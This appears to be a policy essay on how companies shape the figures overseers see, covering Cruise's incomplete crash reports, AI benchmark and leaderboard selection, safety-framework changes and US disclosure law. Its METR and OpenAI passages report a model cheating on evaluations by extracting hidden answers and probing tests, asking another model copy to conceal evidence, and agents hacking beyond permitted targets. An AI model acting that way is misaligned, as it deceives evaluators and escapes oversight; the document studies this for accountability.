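The ten-day report was wrong for a more ordinary reason. The paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates, and in particular how the pedestrian was. One colleague thought he was asking only about her medical condition and said he had no updates. The paralegal then told NHTSA there were none, and no lawyer seems to have looked at the report before he filed it. At GM's urging, Cruise's chief legal officer reviewed the third report, which described the dragging.

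In explaining the omissions, some Cruise employees said they thought the form asked only about the collision itself. A draft answer for a staff meeting argued that the report existed to notify NHTSA of a crash, and that the agency had already seen the full video. The point about the video has some force, because NHTSA had the recording 57 minutes before it had the report, and Cruise can hardly have expected to keep the dragging secret from the agency for long. But as Quinn Emanuel pointed out, the form asked for post-crash details in writing. NHTSA also publishes data from these reports, and an analyst comparing crashes at different companies would have relied on the report without seeing the video.

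### Who found the gap

According to Cruise's staff, a NHTSA official told them on 13 October that the agency had learned only from the video that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian. Three days later NHTSA opened an investigation of four incidents involving Cruise cars and pedestrians. Cruise had reported two of them, and the other two had appeared only on social media.

The California DMV learned from another government agency that a Cruise robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian. The DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage Cruise showed its officials ended when the car first stopped. All but one of the Cruise employees at the meeting remembered showing the full video, and an examination of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably tried to play the full version and that a poor connection had probably hidden the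 end. It also considered the dispute beside the point, because nobody from Cruise had told the DMV about the dragging in words. Employees told the firm's lawyers about secondhand remarks that the company was lucky the officials had not noticed.

The Cruise employee who called the CPUC on 3 October said he had offered the analyst the video and she had declined, but she said in a sworn statement that he had not offered it. On the call, he followed talking points that left out the dragging. Two days after the call, the commission sent Cruise written questions with a 14-day deadline, and Cruise replied on the last day. Its written answers mentioned that the car had pulled over, but only the attached video showed that it had dragged someone.

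### What the omission cost

The DMV acted first. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to run a driverless service and to test without a driver, though the company could still test with a human safety driver (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). One ground was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Another was that its cars were not safe, so Cruise might have lost the permits even if it had given a candid account on 3 October.

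The CPUC's penalty was small. Cruise offered $75,000 to settle. The judge handling the case asked why the company should not pay $112,500, which is $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which, according to the CPUC, it had failed to give the full details. Cruise then raised its offer to that sum, the maximum according to Claims Journal (2024), and the commission settled for it a few months later, in June 2024. SFist (2024) reported that the commission turned down calls for an independent investigation and that Cruise settled with the injured woman for $8 million.

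In September 2024, Cruise settled with NHTSA and paid $1.5 million under the agency's *Consent Order*. It also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. Nobody outside the company seems to have noticed the gaps, so they might have lasted indefinitely.

The criminal case came in November. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record, paid a $500,000 fine and accepted three years of supervision. After that, the government would not pursue the charge if the company had met the terms. The Transportation Department's IG and the FBI had investigated. The IG could investigate a private company directly, as the 1999 transport statute seems to allow, because Cruise had left the dragging out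 of a report that the law required. Investigators would have had a much weaker case if Cruise had omitted it only from its press statements.

The three penalties add up to about $2.1 million. The commercial damage was far greater, but it's harder to trace to the reports, partly because the crash would have hurt the company even if its reports had been perfect. Cruise recalled all 950 of its automated driving systems, lost 11 employees who had been involved in briefing officials, and cut 24% of its staff. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition (Fortune, 2024).

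### The order after 2025

NHTSA rewrote the reporting duty soon afterwards. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025.

| | Before June 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe crashes | Report within one day | Report within five days |
| Update on a fixed date | Required even if nothing was new | Not required without new information |
| Minor crashes of driverless cars | Any property damage counted | Damage must pass a threshold |
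| Driver-assistance crashes where the only trigger was a tow | Counted | Don't count |
| Months without a crash | The company had to say so | No report |

NHTSA calls this streamlining, and some of it is hard to fault. The ten-day update, for instance, gave Cruise a second chance to report the dragging, and Cruise omitted it again. A five-day deadline would have given the paralegal more time to find out what had happened, but it might not have helped, because his colleagues already knew early on the first morning.

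The narrower definition of a reportable crash is a bigger loss. Suppose a carmaker reported 100 driver-assistance crashes in a year, and 30 of them counted only because the car was towed. Under the new order, the same crashes would produce 70 reports, an apparent 30% improvement even though the roads were no safer. Analysts could correct for this if the older records show which crashes qualified only because of the tow. Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, criticised the change and argued that the department should have strengthened the program instead.

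Tesla, whose Autopilot is a driver-assistance feature, may have had the most to gain. The Verge Today cites a Reuters report that President Trump's transition team had considered abolishing the crash-reporting rule as a favour to Tesla. The department kept the rule, and the report is not evidence that anyone wrote the later exemptions specifically for Tesla. Other carmakers that sell driver assistance also benefit from them.

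In 2026 NHTSA asked the White House's budget office, which approves federal requests for information, for permission to keep collecting the crash reports for three more years, according to Truck Driver News. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, sent that May, describes mandatory reporting as essential to the agency's work.

### Statistics, forms and paid investigators

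A company has the most freedom to shape what overseers see when it chooses which safety statistics to publish. For example, if human drivers crash once per million miles on motorways and three times per million on city streets, and drive equally far on each, they average two crashes per million miles. A carmaker whose driver-assistance feature works only on motorways and crashes 1.2 times per million miles could truthfully advertise 40% fewer crashes than the average driver, even though the feature crashes 20% more often than human drivers do on motorways. It could improve the figure further by counting only crashes in which an air bag opened.

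A mandatory form takes some of these choices away from companies. The regulator decides which crashes count and which questions a company must answer, so Cruise's omission was a violation. Boeing, by contrast, could leave its flight-control software unmarked in the documents it gave regulators without stating anything false. The people who filled in Cruise's narrative could have gotten it wrong without bad intentions, simply by being badly informed or reading the question too narrowly, but the form still gave NHTSA a requirement it could enforce against the company.

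But NHTSA found that companies had filled in the form incorrectly, labelling driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems and vice versa. Crash reports also don't show how many miles a company's cars drove, so overseers cannot use them to detect the trick with motorways. To fill that gap at Cruise, the consent order required regular reports on miles travelled in each postal area, traffic violations, and safety measures that the company and NHTSA would agree on. GM withdrew its funding less than three months later, so the arrangement was barely tested. NHTSA closed its defect investigation because of the recall and because no Cruise cars were left on the road.

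Paid outside investigators can see more than the public or the regulator. Cruise gave Quinn Emanuel unlimited access, and the firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. An IG could have demanded many of the documents but could not have forced the employees to talk. Quinn Emanuel blamed Cruise's poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

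The firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and they set the questions. They did not ask it whether the cars were safe, and it did not interview the officials who said Cruise had misled them. Smith (2024), a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed that the report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length and reported nothing about GM's. The report was marked as privileged, and by the time Cruise released it, a judge had already ordered the company to attach it to its settlement papers. Other companies that commission such a review may never have to show it to anyone.

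The most damaging question was whether Cruise meant to hide the dragging. In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel's lawyers wrote that the evidence so far did not establish that Cruise's leaders or employees had intended to mislead regulators. That November, Cruise admitted to a charge of supplying a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. The two do not quite contradict each other. Intent to influence is a looser standard than intent to mislead, prosecutors may have had evidence that the lawyers lacked, and a company can accept a charge because a trial would cost more. Quinn Emanuel had also warned that its document review was unfinished. Even so, anyone who relied only on the lawyers' report would have had a more favorable view of the company than the one it later accepted in court.

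## Which figures do frontier AI developers control, and how have they changed?

Unlike Cruise, which had to answer a regulator's questions, frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly set their own. When a developer releases a model, it publishes a system card with results from tests that it chose and ran itself. Outsiders test the models too, but the developer usually has a say in part of the process, such as which version of the model they receive.

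| Published figure | Who picks the test | Who sets the conditions | Who decides what comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results in a system card | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| An outside evaluation before release | The evaluator | The evaluator, with the access the developer allows | The evaluator, but the developer may have to approve the text |
| A benchmark score that the benchmark's owner checks | The owner | The owner, sometimes with the developer's settings | The owner, but the developer picks which score to advertise |
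| A leaderboard that ranks models by public vote | The voters | The site, but the developer picks the version | The site, but the developer can withdraw an unreleased version |
| A company's internal statistics | The developer | The developer | The developer |

Control over a single column can be enough to change a figure several times over.

### Two scores on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small, unfamiliar games in which a model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. OpenAI launched its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published the model's results the same day. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score on the same set of games was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

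A harness is the software that passes a task to a model and manages what the model remembers. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condensed long sessions so that the model could reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of "reasoning effort", a setting for how much the model reasons before acting.

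| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI put the 99.9% in its launch post and said that Astra had saturated the benchmark. That is the highest of twelve scores, which cover six effort settings in each of two harnesses. The effort setting hardly changes the score in the second harness, but choosing that harness over the first adds 37 points. Even with effort set to none, Astra scored far higher in the second harness than it did at full effort in the first.

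OpenAI had made a reasonable complaint about the Standard harness before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels with OpenAI's own harness. Customers who use Astra through OpenAI's products are likely to have such features switched on, so the higher score may describe the product better. But ARC Prize cannot inspect the reasoning that the second harness preserves, and it wants a common, minimal set-up for comparing companies.

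TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a comparison widely repeated at launch, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, which TNW admitted its own coverage had also made. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, but Astra's did not. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, eight times Sol's 7.8%. If OpenAI's two settings would have tripled Sol's score, the other fair comparison is 99.9% against about 23%. Astra was a large improvement on either basis, but the mismatched comparison exaggerated it.

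ARC Prize has promised to report and label both results, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the two harnesses. The popular claim that Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels still needs a label saying that the result comes from the Provider Adapter.

A developer wants a high score on a test like this, but it may prefer a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, because a high one can oblige it to add safeguards before release. A harness that discards the model's reasoning would then help the company by lowering the score, and the company could publish the result in a system card without anyone outside repeating the test with a different setup.

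### Three answers about cheating

A scoring rule can change a figure even more than a harness can. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found this in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, judged by how long skilled people need for it, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated on METR's fixed suite of software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. It also hid code in its interim submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to mark it.

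The way an evaluator scores cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Suppose a model tries ten tasks of the same length, solving three honestly, failing three and cheating on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the evaluator excludes the four attempts. These tasks would then be beyond the model's horizon, within it or exactly at it, respectively.

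| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

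The 11.3-hour estimate has one advantage, which is that METR settled its rule before seeing these results. But the rule counts an attempt as a failure even when the model might have completed the task honestly, so the estimate could understate what Sol can do. METR published all three estimates and wrote that it considered none of them robust. A developer running the same test for its own system card could have published any one of the three with a truthful description of the method.

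METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, and did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research. When the outside measurement failed, it based these judgments on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the company it was evaluating.

OpenAI also had to approve the post. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed the text before publication, as they had for METR's report on an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR understood the review to cover only confidential material and did not change its conclusions or tone because of it. But it acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

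Figures for bad behaviour are hard to interpret because they count only what is detected. Sol's cheating was fairly easy to see, and OpenAI had told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. This somewhat reassured METR, because a company that catches and reports crude misconduct would probably catch worse. METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models seemed to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

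Three months later OpenAI published a fall of this kind. It had built a new test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation in July. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI reported that Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%.

That may be a real improvement, and OpenAI had good reason to want one. But the company wrote the test, ran it and chose to publish it. Its summary mentions that Sol ran without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, but doesn't mention this for any other model. It would also help to know the number of runs, because a model that stays in bounds in all of 100 runs could still have a true failure rate of about 3%. A reader who took METR's warning seriously would also want to know whether Astra had stopped overstepping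 or had recognised the test.

### Choosing the best of 27

Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into scores that account for the strength of each opponent. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million votes on 243 models and found that the site let some developers test unreleased versions under anonymous labels, then publish the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it launched Llama 4, or 43 counting the site's separate image leaderboard. Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories in that period.

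Developers who pick the top score from many attempts benefit from luck as well as quality. The researchers tested this by entering two identical copies of a small model without telling the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both good enough to be final candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

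In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the site, correctly objected that the margins of error are wide enough to explain the gap between the identical copies. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the gap shows a broken ranking. It doesn't answer the point about selection, because a developer exploits ordinary error when it picks the best of many scores. For example, a developer could enter identical copies of one model, each with a margin of error of 21 points either way, roughly what the researchers' copies had, and pick the highest score.

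| Identical copies entered | Average amount by which the best score exceeds the true one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 16 points |
| 27 | 21 points |
| 50 | 24 points |

LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points from 50 versions with 3,000 votes. The last figure in the table is 24 points, but if the researchers' copies had about 1,000 votes each, tripling the votes would cut it to about 14, close to LMArena's estimate.

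The larger claims are less well supported. Singh and colleagues put the gain in their simulation at about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena pointed out that the gain depends on how widely the simulated versions differ in quality, and that the researchers chose that spread. Most of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard, as they disclosed.

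Still, small gains can change the order at the top. Stanford HAI (2026) gives the leading scores in March 2026 as 1,503 for Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI. An extra 11 points would have moved Google from third place to first. Any such advantage fades as new visitors vote on the released model, because their votes played no part in selecting it.

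Developers can also enter a leaderboard with a version of a model that ordinary users never get. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement in which LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The votes were real and correctly counted, but they were for a different model from the one Meta had released to the public. LMArena added the public version and promised to update its rules.

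LMArena and the researchers nearly agree on the share of votes that goes to open models, but they define "open" differently. LMArena accused the researchers of understating that share as 8.8% when it was 40.9%. The 8.8% covers only models whose makers release everything, including training code. By the researchers' own count, closed models received 61.4% of the data, which leaves 38.6% for open models of every kind.

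LMArena denied favouring any developer. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for. Its September 2025 rules still let a developer test several versions. The developer receives the results privately and may withdraw a version during testing (LMArena, 2025). LMArena now labels a score from votes on an unreleased model "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

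The label deals with luck, but the rules do not require anyone to publish how many versions a developer tested to get a score. Readers need that number to discount the score, as they would the claims of Milgrom's salesman, who shows only his best data. Singh and colleagues had wanted the site to publish every result permanently and to limit each developer to a few private versions at a time, perhaps three.

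### What the transparency scores measure

A separate group of academics has tried to measure how much developers disclose by scoring them on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company publishes the size of its training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average of 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while the best-known developers scored much lower.

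| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 |

The fall in the headline score is a poor guide to how much information companies withdrew, because the index also changed. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. The researchers also made several of the old ones stricter. A company that published as much as in 2024 could therefore have lost points.

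The mix of companies also changed. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) scored between 14 and 32. Excluding them raises the 2025 average to 49 and removes about half of the 17-point fall, although the 2024 average included some companies that dropped out.

Some of the fall was real. AI21 Labs published its model's computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) also reports that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google released the documents for Gemini 2.5 late, which led British lawmakers to ask about its public promises.

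The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30% in a year, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). For companies that declined, the researchers searched for public information themselves. This probably lowers scores, since companies that take part can disclose information for the first time in their reports. Replies from companies after the first round of scoring in 2025 raised the average by nearly 10 points. A score therefore reflects a company's willingness to answer the questionnaire as well as its usual disclosure practices.

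A comparison within the 2025 edition avoids these problems, because every company faced the same questions. Twelve of the 13 published results of capability tests when they released their model, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) did so for risks. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could expose the company to lawsuits. Two companies published enough code and detail for outsiders to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders could not tell how much of a good score came from memorization.

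The index covers the models that companies considered their flagships in May 2025, so it says nothing about Astra or its rivals.

### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

A safety framework is a developer's published statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do at each level. By changing the framework, a developer can end a measure before there is a bad result to hide. OpenAI's first version, from late 2023, had four "tracked" categories, each graded from low to critical. OpenAI published the second version on 15 April 2025.

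| Risk | First version | Version of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Tracked |
| Chemical and biological | Tracked | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological | Tracked | Under research |
| Model autonomy | Tracked | AI self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and self-replication under research |
| Persuasion | Tracked | In neither group |

OpenAI explained the sorting by saying that it tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its published rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of people who misuse its products.

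These reasons have merit. It is better to have a written test for what belongs on the list than to have none, and persuasion is hard to fit to this one because a campaign that slowly changes opinions might do severe harm that is neither immediate nor irreversible. Rules against political misuse may also protect voters better than a laboratory score does.

But a capability test, unlike rules and investigations, estimates what a model could do in the hands of someone who ignores the rules. Once OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, its framework no longer called for a persuasion grade that readers could compare across models. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected in particular that OpenAI had not even moved persuasion to its research category, where it put risks it was still learning to measure. He had thought the inclusion of persuasion was one of the best features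 of the original framework, because other companies' frameworks lacked it.

The new version also dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", Fortune (2025) reported. He was still glad that it had updated the framework, which the law did not strictly require it to do. Others praised the framework's clearer categories and its attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards.

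OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the categories of danger the company tracks but, according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, does not discuss the details of the tests. Even for these dangers, OpenAI can therefore change a test, and so the score, without changing the published framework.

### Telling a justified retirement from a convenient one

Developers and benchmark owners often have good reasons to drop a test. One is that a test can't distinguish between new models if they all pass it. Stanford HAI found that evaluations that were supposed to stay difficult for years are now saturated in months. Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce the results of published research. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later.

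Tests can also be faulty, and the timing of a complaint about a faulty test is hard to interpret. If the answer key is wrong for one question in ten, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90%. Nobody is likely to notice while the best models score 50%. The fault starts to matter when a strong model gets stuck just below 90%, so the company with the most to gain from dropping the test may also be the first to find the fault.

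An outsider therefore learns more by asking what the company published with the change, because whether the change helped the company doesn't settle the matter.

| Change | Who decided | What an outsider can check | What still allows a comparison with the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second harness for ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize | Scores under both harnesses, and the testing code | Scores from the Standard harness |
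| New tests in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis | A changelog that names each replacement | Results on the tests it kept |
| New indicators in the transparency index | The researchers | A chart of how the old indicators relate to the new | Nine unchanged indicators |
| The end of tracking for persuasion | OpenAI | Five criteria for tracking a danger | No grade to compare |

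The second row shows that declaring a redefinition takes little effort. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines several benchmarks into one score, announced version 4.3 of its index with a short list of changes. It moved one coding benchmark from version 2.1 to 4.0 and replaced a banking test with an office automation test. Readers can then tell that scores from versions 4.2 and 4.3 are not directly comparable. A recast series, with the old scores recalculated by the new method, would let them compare the two.

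The best evidence comes from running the old and new measures side by side, at least for one round of models. ARC Prize did this with its harnesses. OpenAI had argued that the Standard harness held its models back, and the paired scores showed by how much. If OpenAI had persuaded ARC Prize to replace the old harness, the jump from 7.8% to 99.9% would have been recorded as progress by the model alone.

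A company's earlier statements are also worth reading. In Afghanistan, the military called its district ratings important before it said they had little value. A developer would deserve the same suspicion if it put a benchmark score at the top of a launch post and then called the benchmark meaningless when a competitor overtook it, but much less if it had published its doubts while it was still in the lead.

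It also helps to check whether a company applies its reason for retiring a measure to the figures that make it look good. Saturation is a good reason to retire a test, yet OpenAI's launch post for Astra presented saturated results on three benchmarks as achievements: 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws. A first near-perfect score is news, and OpenAI was open about the saturation. But customers would learn almost nothing if it kept advertising the same scores for later models.

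The choice of replacement needs the closest look. Anthropic argued in June that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI is speeding up its own development, and that doing so requires direct evidence from inside the companies. This is probably right, since nobody else can see how its engineers work. But a company that gathers such evidence about itself chooses what to count, whom to ask and which months to report, and outsiders can't run their own test to check the result. The company could let an outside evaluator see the underlying records, or at least fix its method in advance and publish the figure on a set date, whether or not it has gone up.

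## Which rules stop a measure from being withdrawn or redefined?

A developer that promises to publish a figure on a set date can drop the promise unless a rule requires it to keep it. US agencies, listed companies and medical researchers already work under rules of this kind. Some require an organisation to publish a measure and warn readers before ending it. Others require it to explain a new definition, commit to its measures in advance, open its raw data to an auditor, or answer in court for what it left out. The clearest test of the duty to publish came in 2025, when judges in Washington twice had to decide whether the government could take its information offline.

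### A duty to publish and to give notice

A clause in the Paperwork Reduction Act, which governs how US agencies collect and share information, seems to fit the problem. It requires an agency to give "adequate notice" when it starts, substantially changes or ends any of its "significant information dissemination products". A web page of monthly waiting times could well be such a product. The Act also separately requires agencies to ensure that the public has timely access to their information.

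On 29 January 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal civil service, gave agencies until 5 p.m. on 31 January to take down all public web pages that promoted "gender ideology". Doctors for America's *Amended Complaint* (2025) lists material that the health agencies then removed without notice, including a survey of teenagers' health that had been online since at least 1999, data on HIV, figures from fertility clinics, and an index of the communities most vulnerable in an emergency. Some of this material has no obvious connection with gender.

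Doctors for America, a non-profit group of physicians and medical trainees, sued, and the city of San Francisco joined the suit. In February, Judge John Bates ordered the agencies to restore pages while the case continued. They did so, but added to many of the pages a statement that the administration rejected their contents. In July, Bates struck down OPM's instruction, finding that OPM had no power to issue it and that it gave staff two days or less to comply, without detailed reasons. But he ruled for the agencies on the count that contained the notice claim, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management*.

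The other case concerned spending. After Congress appropriates money, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, releases it to agencies through documents called apportionments, whose footnotes can restrict how an agency spends it. A 2022 statute required OMB to post each apportionment online within two business days of approving it, and a 2023 statute made the requirement permanent. OMB took the database down in March 2025. The executive branch told Congress that it now considered the statute unconstitutional, according to the federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit, 2025).

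Two non-profits, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) and Protect Democracy, brought separate suits. OMB argued that publication interfered with the President's authority over spending and exposed internal deliberation. Judge Emmet Sullivan found no deliberation to protect, because an apportionment is a final decision that binds the agency. He ends the introduction to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) by telling OMB "to stop violating the law!" But like Bates, he rejected the claim about notice, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Office of Management and Budget*.

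| | Health web pages | Apportionment database |
|---|---|---|
| Went offline | End of January 2025 | About 24 March 2025 |
| Claim that the agency gave no proper notice | Failed | Failed |
| What won the case | OPM had no power to give the order and did not justify it | Two statutes that require publication, and the Paperwork Reduction Act's duty to give the public access |
| What the judge ordered back | Pages on which the plaintiffs relied | The whole database, including the months it had missed |
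| Appeal | None | Pending in May 2026 |

The spending statutes leave an agency little room for argument because they cover every document of a certain type, and anyone can check whether OMB has missed the deadline. The notice clause depends on the words "adequate" and "significant", and the agency makes the first judgement on both. While the health case was still open, the agencies reviewed each disputed page to decide whether it was "significant", according to their *Final Status Report* (May 2025). They concluded that the clause applied to none of the pages, but offered to give notice before changing four.

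Bates refused to ban future removals because the government could go "back to the drawing board" and write a lawful policy, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Judge vacates Trump administration's removal of health web pages*. The administration had objected that losing the case would threaten its freedom to choose what to say. That objection is fair for advice and opinion, since a new government need not keep publishing its predecessor's views. It is much weaker for a dataset, such as a count of teenagers who vape, because the data don't express a view.

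The remedy also depended on who had sued. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) told the plaintiffs to list the pages they relied on, and the agencies then checked whether they had altered or removed each one because of the order. The *Final Status Report* (December 2025) records that they had finished with all 222 listed pages. Pages that no doctor or city official in the case had used could stay offline. No inspector general took part in either suit, and an IG can report a missing table but cannot order its return. The rule therefore works only if somebody outside government notices the loss and can afford to sue.

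### How the database came back with gaps

OMB restored the database on 15 August 2025, 144 days after taking it down. CREW then found that some of the restored documents were no longer complete, because their footnotes allowed an agency to spend money only under a "spend plan" agreed with OMB, and OMB was not publishing the plans. One footnote limited the Department of Health and Human Services to paying salaries and sums already required by law unless it had an agreed plan.

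CREW counted 131 such documents among the 2,245 that OMB approved between 24 March and 5 September 2025, or 5.8%. Among the 22,361 approved between August 2021 and 21 March 2025, the share was under 0.25%. The practice therefore became at least 23 times as common, and the growth coincided with months when nobody outside could see the documents.

OMB replied that earlier administrations had not published spend plans either. That was true, but earlier footnotes had mostly told an agency to submit a plan before spending, whereas the new ones made the plan's contents binding. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), issued on 28 January, Sullivan held that a binding plan is part of the apportionment, and ordered OMB to post every such plan since March 2025 and all future ones. He did not find that OMB had adopted the new footnotes to hide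 anything.

In May 2026 CREW asked him to set deadlines for compliance. CREW and Protect Democracy's *Appellees Brief* (2026) has a section on what they call OMB's noncompliance. The appeal was still pending that month, according to Public Citizen, whose lawyers represent CREW. After more than a year, the information had not been fully restored, despite a precise statute, two court victories and the appeals court's refusal to suspend the order.

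If Congress had required the publication of callback waits in a statute like the one on apportionments, the Social Security Administration would have broken the law by removing them from its page in 2025. The notice clause covers only "significant" products, and the agency could have argued that its page was not one.

### A duty to explain a new definition

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) deals with redefinition more directly. Its *Commission Guidance on Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition* (2020) covers the part of a listed company's reports in which managers explain its results. Companies put many figures there that accounting standards do not define. The SEC's examples, as listed by the law firm Goodwin (2020), include monthly active users, staff turnover and the number of data breaches.

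The SEC generally expects a company to define each such figure clearly and explain how it is calculated, why it is useful to investors, and how managers use it, according to KPMG's *SEC issues MD&A guidance on KPIs and metrics* (2020). If a company changes the method, it should consider explaining what changed, why, and how the change affected the figures. If the change is important enough, the company should consider recasting the earlier figures.

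Suppose an app company counts anyone who opens its app during a quarter as active. In the fourth quarter, it also starts counting people who only read its messages by email.

| Quarter | Old definition (millions) | New definition (millions) | What the company publishes without recasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 57 | 50 |
| 2 | 49 | 56.5 | 49 |
| 3 | 48 | 56 | 48 |
| 4 | 47 | 55 | 55 |

The last column shows a rise of 15% from the third quarter to the fourth, but the number fell by about 2% under both the old definition and the new one. The whole increase comes from changing the definition between quarters. Every figure the company published was accurate. A footnote defining "active" would not have revealed the fall, because a reader would still have needed the third-quarter figure under the new definition, 56 million.

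Recasting depends on old records. If the company had not tracked email readers before the fourth quarter, it could not fill in the new column. It could still measure the fourth quarter both ways and scale up the earlier figures by the ratio of 55 to 47, which turns the first quarter's 50 million into 58.5 million. That estimate is higher than the true figure in this example, 57 million, because email readers made up a smaller share of users at the start of the year. But unlike the published series, it shows the correct direction of change.

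Social Security had this problem in April 2025, when it stopped counting the same call several times and the auditors could not recalculate earlier figures using the corrected method. The change was honest, and a rule requiring the agency to keep its old method would have preserved an error.

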